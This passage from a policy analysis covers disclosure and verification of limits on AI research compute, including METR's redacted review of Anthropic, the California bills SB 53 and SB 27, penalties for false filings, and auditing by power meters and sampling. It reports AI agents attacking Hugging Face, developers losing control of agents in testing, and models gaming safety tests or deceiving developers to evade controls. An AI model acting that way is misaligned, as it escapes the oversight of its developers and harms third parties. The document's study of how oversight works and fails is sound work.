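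Her point about compliance holds for research inside the open system, but a secret project could use everything the others published while publishing nothing itself. Under an ordinary moratorium, a hidden data centre might fall behind because its staff worked alone, but under Plan A it would have the world's best methods from the start. Total transparency would therefore make finding undeclared chips more important. All sides also have to start at the same time, because a company that opened its research alone would teach its rivals a great deal and learn nothing in return.

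### Evidence that nobody yet knows how to audit

The second argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is more modest and more useful in practice. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing them because the profession has agreed on what correct books look like, but Cotra points out that no such standards exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies publish results from tests of good behaviour, but they may have trained their models to do well on those tests. Most of their safety claims are too general to prove or disprove.

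Cotra concludes that, for now, outside investigators should publish as much evidence as possible instead of issuing verdicts. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods and find out whether they work. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently because they gain much less from faster development. Readers could also judge the investigators' work, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly investigator. Cotra accepts some limits on what investigators publish. For example, when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its code or the instructions it gave to AI models.

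Her argument applies much more to evidence about danger than to evidence about compliance with a cap. Once regulators have settled the counting rules, an inspector can measure whether a company used more than its permitted chip-hours, much as one would weigh the uranium in a store, and report the result without publishing the records. Deciding whether a model's behaviour in a test is alarming requires interpretation, so a verdict published without the evidence is much less useful.

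### What METR could show about Anthropic

Anthropic prefers to show selected outsiders what it will not publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive.

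METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic was an early test of this approach. METR did the work with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and without payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. A table in the report lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

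These terms were better than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of another review, which came out in October. Anthropic made no redactions, but a veto does harm even if it is never used, because readers cannot know how many critical reports were never published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a report from February 2026, drew attention to the use of non-public evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

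Readers of the November assessment can conclude that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster than before. Their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR published these analytical choices, so outsiders can dispute them.

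Readers have much less to go on in judging the cause of the acceleration. METR's figure of about 80 percent for AI's part in it is a subjective judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain about how to combine it. If the evidence had been clear, readers would have lost little by relying on a summary. Because it was not, the 80 percent is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the team was not unanimous even about the doubling.

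Readers learn nothing about how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. For an agreement on pacing, this is a bigger loss than the redactions, because a regulator with the right powers could still read a redacted passage, while the unfinished check produced no results to read. A company should therefore not be able to cancel a check that a disclosure rule requires.

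Anthropic's August report shows how a public version can mislead without being false. According to Brinsa, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

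A committee of the British parliament has tried to obtain the unredacted assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that such concerns were a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

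Byrne has the stronger argument, although a company may reasonably worry about leaks and about how many other parliaments will ask. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts that the investigation required them. He wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

If only a regulator can see a company's data, the public must trust the regulator's judgment. Officials may come to depend on the company for expertise and future jobs, and outsiders cannot tell a lenient decision from a correct one. METR faced milder versions of these pressures. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. It disclosed both facts voluntarily,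 but a law could require regulators and auditors to make similar disclosures.

### How weapons inspectorates keep secrets

The chemical and nuclear inspectorates have handled industrial secrets for decades. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention deals only with confidentiality. Members can mark what they submit as confidential, and the OPCW classifies sensitive material as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff see only what they need for their work and sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. Where it can, the OPCW stores data in a form that does not directly identify the factory.

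Other members still receive the declarations they need to judge compliance, so the confidentiality grades control how governments handle the information but do not keep it from rivals altogether. The public gets general information about how members are carrying out the treaty, and more only if the member concerned agrees. A special commission can consider disputes about leaks, but the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. AI companies might not accept that, since a single leaked training method could be worth far more to a rival than most details of a chemical plant. An AI inspectorate might therefore need a compensation fund.

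The IAEA shares less, since its standard safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, allows it to pass specific information only to its governing board and to staff who need it. The board can publish summary figures on nuclear material if the countries concerned agree. A country may ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. The same arrangement would suit training code, because an inspector could read it on the developer's machines and take away only a conclusion.

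Every year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about the countries it inspects, but not the measurements behind them. Governments mostly accept this because accounting for nuclear material has established methods and the agency has a good technical reputation. Reports that it circulates among governments are harder to keep confidential. Journalists have often obtained its restricted reports on Iran within hours of their circulation. An AI inspectorate should expect anything it sends to all members to leak, so it should leave research methods out of those reports.

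### When competitors exchange their plans

Telling a regulator about a planned training run is legally simple, but telling a competitor may raise antitrust problems. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a promise between two developers to train smaller models could look like such an agreement. A safety motive may not excuse it, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction. Exchanging plans is not automatically illegal, but a court can treat it as evidence of a secret deal.

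Belfield argues that companies avoid the problem if they publish the information or give it to a government. When rivals need to exchange something directly, such as details of their security, he suggests they share only what is necessary or go through a third party. Cotra reports that researchers mostly learn how other companies handle safety from public documents, because sharing privately is legally and socially difficult. She adds that these documents seldom have enough detail for another company to copy the practices they describe.

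On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that they held similar opinions. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A private pact with dates and FLOP limits would be much easier to challenge in court, but voluntary pacing would require such a pact.

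Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. The argument for a waiver is that, without one, cautious lawyers will block even harmless exchanges and companies cannot safely promise each other restraint. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent, since it gives companies a legal defence when they cooperate under a government-supervised agreement. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

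Opponents of an antitrust exemption can answer that executives who meet to discuss a training limit could also discuss prices, or choose a limit that keeps newcomers out. The exemption would prevent customers who suspected this from suing. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

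Guidance is probably enough for incidents and security threats, but it could hardly authorise rivals to agree on how much to train. If a law sets the cap, the companies do not need to agree, because each obeys the law separately and sends its plans to the regulator. An exemption therefore matters mainly for a voluntary pact, where it should cover only talks that the government attends and records.

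### Who should see what

| Disclosure | Who sees the details | What the public sees | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registers and transfers** | Treaty partners, through the inspectorate | National civilian totals | Partners must look for missing chips, but details of military sites would help attackers |
| **Chip sales and cloud rentals** | Regulator | Quarterly totals | They expose customers' plans |
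| **Planned training runs** | Regulator; treaty partners for runs near the limit | Dates and FLOP, after the run | Early publication reveals release plans |
| **Training code and data** | Auditor, on the developer's premises | A general description of the data | Published methods loosen a compute cap |
| **Compute of finished models** | Everyone | The total and how the developer counted it | Its value to rivals falls once the model is out |
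| **Compute allocation** | Auditor, who sees the job logs | Shares and total chip-hours | Rivals and the public have to judge restraint |
| **Evidence about risk, including AI's share of research** | Regulator | Everything except narrow redactions | No settled standard exists for a verdict |
| **Incidents** | Regulator and affected parties, at once | A full account once repairs are complete | Others can protect themselves |
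| **Security measures** | Regulator | Whether they meet the required level | Details would help a thief |
| **Enforcement records** | Treaty partners | Numbers of inspections and violations | Outsiders can notice a government that does not look |

Companies would probably object most to publishing how they allocate compute. The total and the share given to each use would show rivals roughly how much research a company can do, but not which experiments it runs. If these figures stayed confidential, a competitor that was holding back would have to rely entirely on an auditor it might not have chosen. Anthropic has already published a few such figures of its own, so it would be hard to argue that they are too sensitive for any company to release.

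It is harder to decide how much to disclose about planned training runs. Under a moratorium, treaty partners need to know about them beforehand. Under a cap that allows large runs, a regulator could keep the dates and FLOP confidential and tell rivals only that every declared run is within the limit.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* treats when people learn something and who learns it as separate decisions. Delay is a useful compromise for research methods, since a technique that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years. A law could make redactions in a risk report expire after a year unless the company persuaded the regulator to renew them. The regulator should also read the full text and decide which redactions to allow, because a company that edits the evidence against itself will tend to remove too much.

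## Writing disclosure duties into law

A regulator needs legal authority to read a company's full risk report or overrule its redactions. California, New York and the European Union already require developers of the largest AI models to report on them, and so does Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws are meant to inform governments and the public about dangerous models. None of them limits compute, and they collect little of the information needed for such a limit.

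### What developers must already report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples would need about 290 days to reach that threshold. Anyone who releases such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. Further duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

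Those larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, protect the parameters of unreleased models and respond to incidents. They must review it every year, according to Brookings. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

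Other reports go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. From 2027 the public will get anonymised yearly summaries.

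The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters counts only if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, the law mainly covers actual catastrophes and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an AI agent breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody, its developer may have no duty to report it.

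New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely copies SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it would cover a 100-day run on those 10,000 H100s. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins. It must also record the total training compute and provide it on request. Most leading developers, but not Meta, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Under the code, developers send the Commission a safety report on each model and report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on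 the harm.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Threshold** | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Similar to California | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| **What the public sees** | Safety framework, report on each release | Similar to California | Summary of the training data |
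| **What the regulator sees** | Incidents, risks from internal use | Similar to California | Notice of large models, training compute, safety reports, incidents |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
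| **Whistleblowers** | Protects staff who work on safety risks | Relies on general labour law | Relies on the EU's whistleblower directive |

Under the EU's rules, a regulator could learn of a large training run in time to ask about it. But developers do not have to report their experiments, their total stock of chips or how much of their compute goes to research, and chip makers and cloud companies do not have to report anything about their customers. According to the California Assembly, the state's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required operators of computer clusters to know who their customers are and be able to shut down a training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 has no such requirement.

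The United States briefly had a rule that came closer. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the Commerce Department any ongoing or planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the location and total power of any computer cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s running at peak speed, roughly 6,000 times the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. The department proposed quarterly reports covering runs planned for the next six months, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. A new president can revoke a duty that rests only on an executive order, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote of Congress.

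Staff may notice a breach before any regulator does, but SB 53 gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips would probably be the first to see an undeclared training run, but may well not be eligible. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, so it would cover this engineer if the limit on training were set by law, but probably not if the company had only promised to observe one.

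### How developers have complied

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government is supposed to check. So far California has done much more to set up disclosure than checking. Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that it provides no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general.

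The first public accusation came from outside the government. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the watchdog argued that the company had not put in place the safeguards its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

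The dispute shows a weakness of holding companies to rules they write themselves. A precise framework exposes the company that wrote it to fines, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague one. A compute limit would avoid this particular problem if the legislature defined it.

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) advise on how to implement SB 53 and similar laws. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules that may soon be out of date. But they want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents. They also consider the law inadequate for AI that fully automates AI research. Few people understand both the models and the law, and those who do move between employers. One of the study's writers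 has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives the developers' reports.

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has made developers more open. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney, so a developer can evidently disclose far more than most do. But IBM's models are not at the frontier, and it has fewer secrets to lose.

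The most serious case so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. OpenAI later admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted letters.

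OpenAI has not yet answered these claims in court. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a challenge every major laboratory faces, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to.

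Bonta sued under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53, according to the complaint's title page. One reason may be SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, since the complaint's introduction describes break-ins and stolen access but no injuries. Another may be the size of the fines. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, and Anthropic spent about that much on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. Bonta's office is still monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

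### California's bills to limit research

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Senator Josh Becker went further on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, by introducing SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It appears to be the first American bill to combine a report on compute allocation with a cap on research.

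SB 27 would apply to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and pay, and has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It would impose two limits from 1 April 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The first caps the share of compute that goes to frontier research. The second is a deployment lag, during which the developer may train, test and sell a new model, or use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate frontier research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the lag. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they list its flaws at length.

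The lag starts from the developer's last change to the model's parameters. This largely solves the problem of deciding when a model is new, because a stronger model would restart the lag even if the company called it an update. But a small safety fix would also restart the lag, so a company might delay the fix until the lag was over. The legislature could exempt fixes that the regulator has approved in advance.

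Developers would publish monthly reports covering how they divide their compute among research, customers and reducing risks, what their models can do, and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would verify these reports. At least three would come out during a 100-day training run. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could slow development in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

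Verification would start far too late. The cap would begin in April 2027 but independent checks only in October 2028, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending has, its total would increase by a factor of

4¹·⁵ = 8

before anyone outside had checked a single report. For those 18 months the figures would resemble the early Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories estimated their own pollution.

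A company could also choose how to count. SB 27 measures compute in operations and lets each developer pick its method. Suppose half of a company's useful capacity is on chips that perform twice as many counted operations for the same useful work as the other half. If the company puts all of its research on the chips with the lower count, research that takes 30 percent of its useful capacity appears in the report as

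0.30 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 20 percent

Google, which has many kinds of chip, would have more opportunity to do this than a company with only one kind. A regulator could prevent it by publishing one conversion table for everyone.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model trained just under the threshold in April 2029 will match one that took almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2027. A developer could train its research assistants just below the threshold and use them without waiting out the lag, and perhaps without counting their work towards the cap. The exemption would be simple to remove, and the lag would probably achieve little if the exemption stayed.

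The April date is optimistic for procedural reasons too. A new California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year, unless two thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent. The legislature does not start most of its work until 4 January, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign the bill.

A companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The state would assign the evaluators, which leaves less room for doubt than letting companies choose their own. The Office of Emergency Services could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form and calls SB 27 "a lot more aggressive". He endorses both bills and reports that several employees of leading laboratories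 do too, though one at OpenAI had doubts, with some reason, about capping the share of compute used for research.

Another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and SB 11 is apparently part of that package.

### Proposals in Congress and from Anthropic

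Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer reported on 4 December that none had become law.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Unless the final text also covered internal use, a developer could still use an unapproved model for its own research, unseen by outsiders. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest towards controlling the pace of AI development. It would place government evaluators inside companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by 3 January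 2027, when the current Congress ends.

A separate Senate draft from September would have imposed a "duty of care" on developers. The commerce secretary could have asked a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would have shifted some of the work of producing evidence onto developers. But "reasonable steps" is a safety standard, and a company could meet it while greatly increasing its research compute.

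Three of the five principles in the legislation Amodei outlined in November would give the government the information it would need to enforce the other two, the speed limits on self-improvement and pacing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages other companies to admit embedded evaluators voluntarily, as Anthropic has. A statute's main addition would be to prevent a company from withdrawing its consent, as Anthropic did when it dropped METR's check of its compute midway.

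### What a false statement costs

A legislature can require a company to report the same figure in its safety framework, a filing with a regulator or a financial report, and the consequences of lying would be very different in each.

| | Safety framework | Statutory filing | Financial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides what it contains** | The developer, within broad headings | The legislature or regulator | Financial regulators, guided by what matters to investors |
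| **Unlawful statement** | Materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith (SB 53) | Knowingly false on a material point (US federal law) | False on a point that matters to investors, and usually made knowingly or recklessly |
| **Who can take action** | State attorney general | Regulator and prosecutors | Regulator, prosecutors and shareholders |
| **Possible penalty** | $1 million per violation | Up to five years in prison; under the EU AI Act, up to 3 percent of revenue | Damages to shareholders; up to 20 years in prison for an executive who wilfully certifies a false report |

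Disclosure in financial reports carries the harshest penalties, and it helped make American mines safer. Staff also have a reason to report violations, since the US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. But private companies don't file these reports, and a lie about compute counts as fraud only if it matters to investors. If a company secretly exceeded a research cap, its shareholders might profit, and they would then have no loss to sue over until someone exposed the breach.

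A statutory filing seems the best place for compute figures. The law can define the number and require a named executive to sign it under penalty of perjury, as people do with their tax returns. Prosecutors would find it much easier to prove that a reported 35 percent was false when the logs showed 50 percent than to prove that a company did not "take safety seriously". Publicly traded companies could repeat the figure in their annual reports, which would add penalties under securities law and take little extra work.

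The penalty for lying also has to be larger than the penalty for the breach itself. Suppose a company has exceeded its cap and would pay a fine B if it admitted this. If it files a false report instead, it pays nothing unless the regulator finds out, which happens with probability p. It then pays B and a further fine L for the lie. Honesty is cheaper when

p × (B + L) ≥ B

or, rearranged,

L ≥ B × (1 − p) / p

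If a regulator catches 25 percent of false reports, and a violator caught lying pays for both the lie and the breach, the fine for lying must be at least three times the fine for the breach to make honesty worthwhile. If the two fines were equal, the regulator would have to catch at least half of all false reports.

SB 27 would allow fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. At $1 million a day, fines for a forbidden run of 100 days would total $100 million, which is less than one day of Anthropic's recent compute spending. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, even 0.1 percent would raise the total to $4 billion. Lifland and colleagues note that the bill has no criminal penalties, so an executive who approved a false report would not risk prison.

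### Objections and replies

The present thresholds, such as $1 billion a year in research spending, largely spare small companies the burden that critics of reporting duties often cite. The California Assembly described an earlier version of SB 53 as a "light-touch" approach for the largest developers. Exempting small companies creates a loophole, because a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any lag and sell the results back. Legislators could narrow this loophole, without requiring the startup to file anything, by making the large developer report any research it buys or receives from others.

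Companies can also object that a duty to publish is compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. Since a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, but they are stricter about requiring businesses to express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In 2015 another appeals court struck down a rule requiring companies to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free", which it thought forced them to confess moral guilt.

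A safety framework is more open to such a challenge than a count of chip-hours, because it requires a company to state its views on a disputed danger. The count looks much more like ordinary business data, provided the form uses neutral labels; a heading such as "dangerous research" would invite a lawsuit. Confidential filings with a regulator are probably safest, but rivals and the public could not use them to judge a company's restraint, so a legislature may want to publish the totals and accept some legal risk.

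Critics also complain that much of what companies disclose is unusable. The frameworks required by SB 53 describe companies' intentions in general terms, and companies may redact them to protect trade secrets. ARI criticizes the law but credits it with letting independent experts examine company practices, as in the accusation against OpenAI in February. But an expert who finds a suspicious passage can only refer it to the attorney general, with no assurance of a response. The remedy is to require fewer descriptions of policy and more figures in a fixed format, and to name an official who must respond when the figures are inconsistent.

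Supporters of limits worry instead that disclosure will replace limits. A company can welcome a reporting law because it calms the public and costs little, and legislators can claim to have acted. California's history partly supports this worry, because the state passed SB 53 only after Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill. Yet the weaker law did not stop lawmakers from proposing limits 14 months later. Singer and colleagues never meant the law to be final and expect the evidence it produces to inform later policy. It is too early to credit SB 53's reports with the proposed limits, since the bills followed a series of publicised incidents and the public has not yet seen even a summary of the incident reports.

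The worry has more basis in Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the September draft would override state AI laws. According to Newsweek, a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, though nobody has formally introduced it. If such a law required only disclosure, it could override SB 27's cap and lag without replacing them. Congress could set one national reporting form, which would give companies the uniform rules they ask for, and still let states impose limits.

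## Checking disclosures and responding when they fail

A law can make it a crime to lie about compute, but a prosecutor still needs evidence that a reported figure is false. Whoever checks a declaration must determine whether it is both accurate and complete. Auditors can verify much of what a company declares from its own records, but those records are little help in finding omissions, because a company with a secret data centre will not mention it there.

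Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split each question in two, which gives a checker four things to establish:

| What the checker has to establish | Main checks |
|---|---|
| **The declared work took place as described** | Audits of logs and bills, embedded evaluators, repeating part of the computation |
| **The declared work kept to the rule** | Review of code and data, tests of models |
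| **Known data centres did nothing else** | Power and network measurements |
| **Nobody has hidden a large group of chips** | Supply records, satellite images, intelligence |

Whistleblowers can help with all four kinds of check. A cheater needs to defeat only one kind and will pick the easiest, so the weakest one largely determines the chance of catching a violation. Excellent audits of declared data centres achieve little if nobody looks for hidden ones. A cap on research compute needs all four kinds of check, while a cap on how many chips a country may own needs only the check in the last row, because what the chips are used for does not matter.

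### Testing what a company has declared

Large developers probably already keep good records of their compute use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects them to track compute meticulously because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. It identifies sorting the uses into categories as the main difficulty. An auditor can check developers' records against those of cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, backed by bills and usage records. Reporting twice a year may be enough for export controls but is too slow for a limit on training runs.

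Companies have a motive to classify borderline work as something other than research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers from Anthropic's registration statement that the company sells less computing than customers would buy, to keep more for research. If so, Anthropic values an extra hour of research more than the revenue it gives up, and a cap on research would tempt any company in that position to relabel research as other work.

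Embedded evaluators can watch the work as it happens instead of reading about it later. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditors who check whether a company's staff still understand the research that AI produces. They would see code changes, experiments and compute allocation, and would choose most cases by judgement and some at random. Evaluators enforcing a compute cap could use the same mix, choosing suspicious projects by judgement and using the random cases to estimate how common errors are across the company.

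A checker can also repeat part of the computation. If a company says a particular training run turned one saved version of a model into the next, someone with the code and data can rerun a short stretch and compare the results. Rounding differs when chips add the same numbers in a different order, so the company must also record such details. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible when a model is answering requests. But the checker needs computers that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, and rival states have none yet.

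Electricity meters are much easier to install but can leave a lot of hidden computation undetected. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a record of power use could fail to rule out, and took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, this was 116 percent of the declared capacity, so the meter ruled out almost nothing. One specific schedule they tested could hide at least 41 percent. When the checker could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent in the most restricted case.

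That is a large improvement and might be good enough for a cap on research compute, but 5.9 percent is still too much for a moratorium. If the same figure held for the 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples, that share of their output over 100 days would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

### How much a random sample can find

No auditor can examine every job at a large developer, so Dean and Larsen's report relies on a random sample of 30 projects, weighted by compute. If the company has misclassified a share m of the compute it reports as other work, the chance of drawing at least one misclassified project is

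1 − (1 − m)³⁰

If 5 percent of projects are misreported, a random sample of 30 has about a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one of them. If 1 percent are misreported, the chance is only about 26 percent, and the auditor would need to draw about 300 projects to raise it to 95 percent.

How much a missed error matters depends on the size of the cap. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company under pacing spends 20 percent of its compute on capabilities and 73 percent on other work. Misclassifying 5 percent of that other work would let it do 18 percent more capabilities research than it reports, while misclassifying 1 percent would add less than 4 percent. A sample of 30 is fairly likely to include an error if 5 percent is misclassified, but likely to miss the problem at 1 percent, when it matters little.

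If auditors recognise only half of the misclassified projects they draw, their chance of finding one falls from 79 to 53 percent at the higher error rate, and from 26 to 14 percent at the 1 percent rate. With a new sample every two weeks, they would draw 780 projects in a year and still have a 98 percent chance of finding a misclassified project at the 1 percent rate. But this assumes that the results of each draw are independent. Auditors who misunderstand one kind of project will misjudge it every time, so a second team with different expertise should review some of the same cases.

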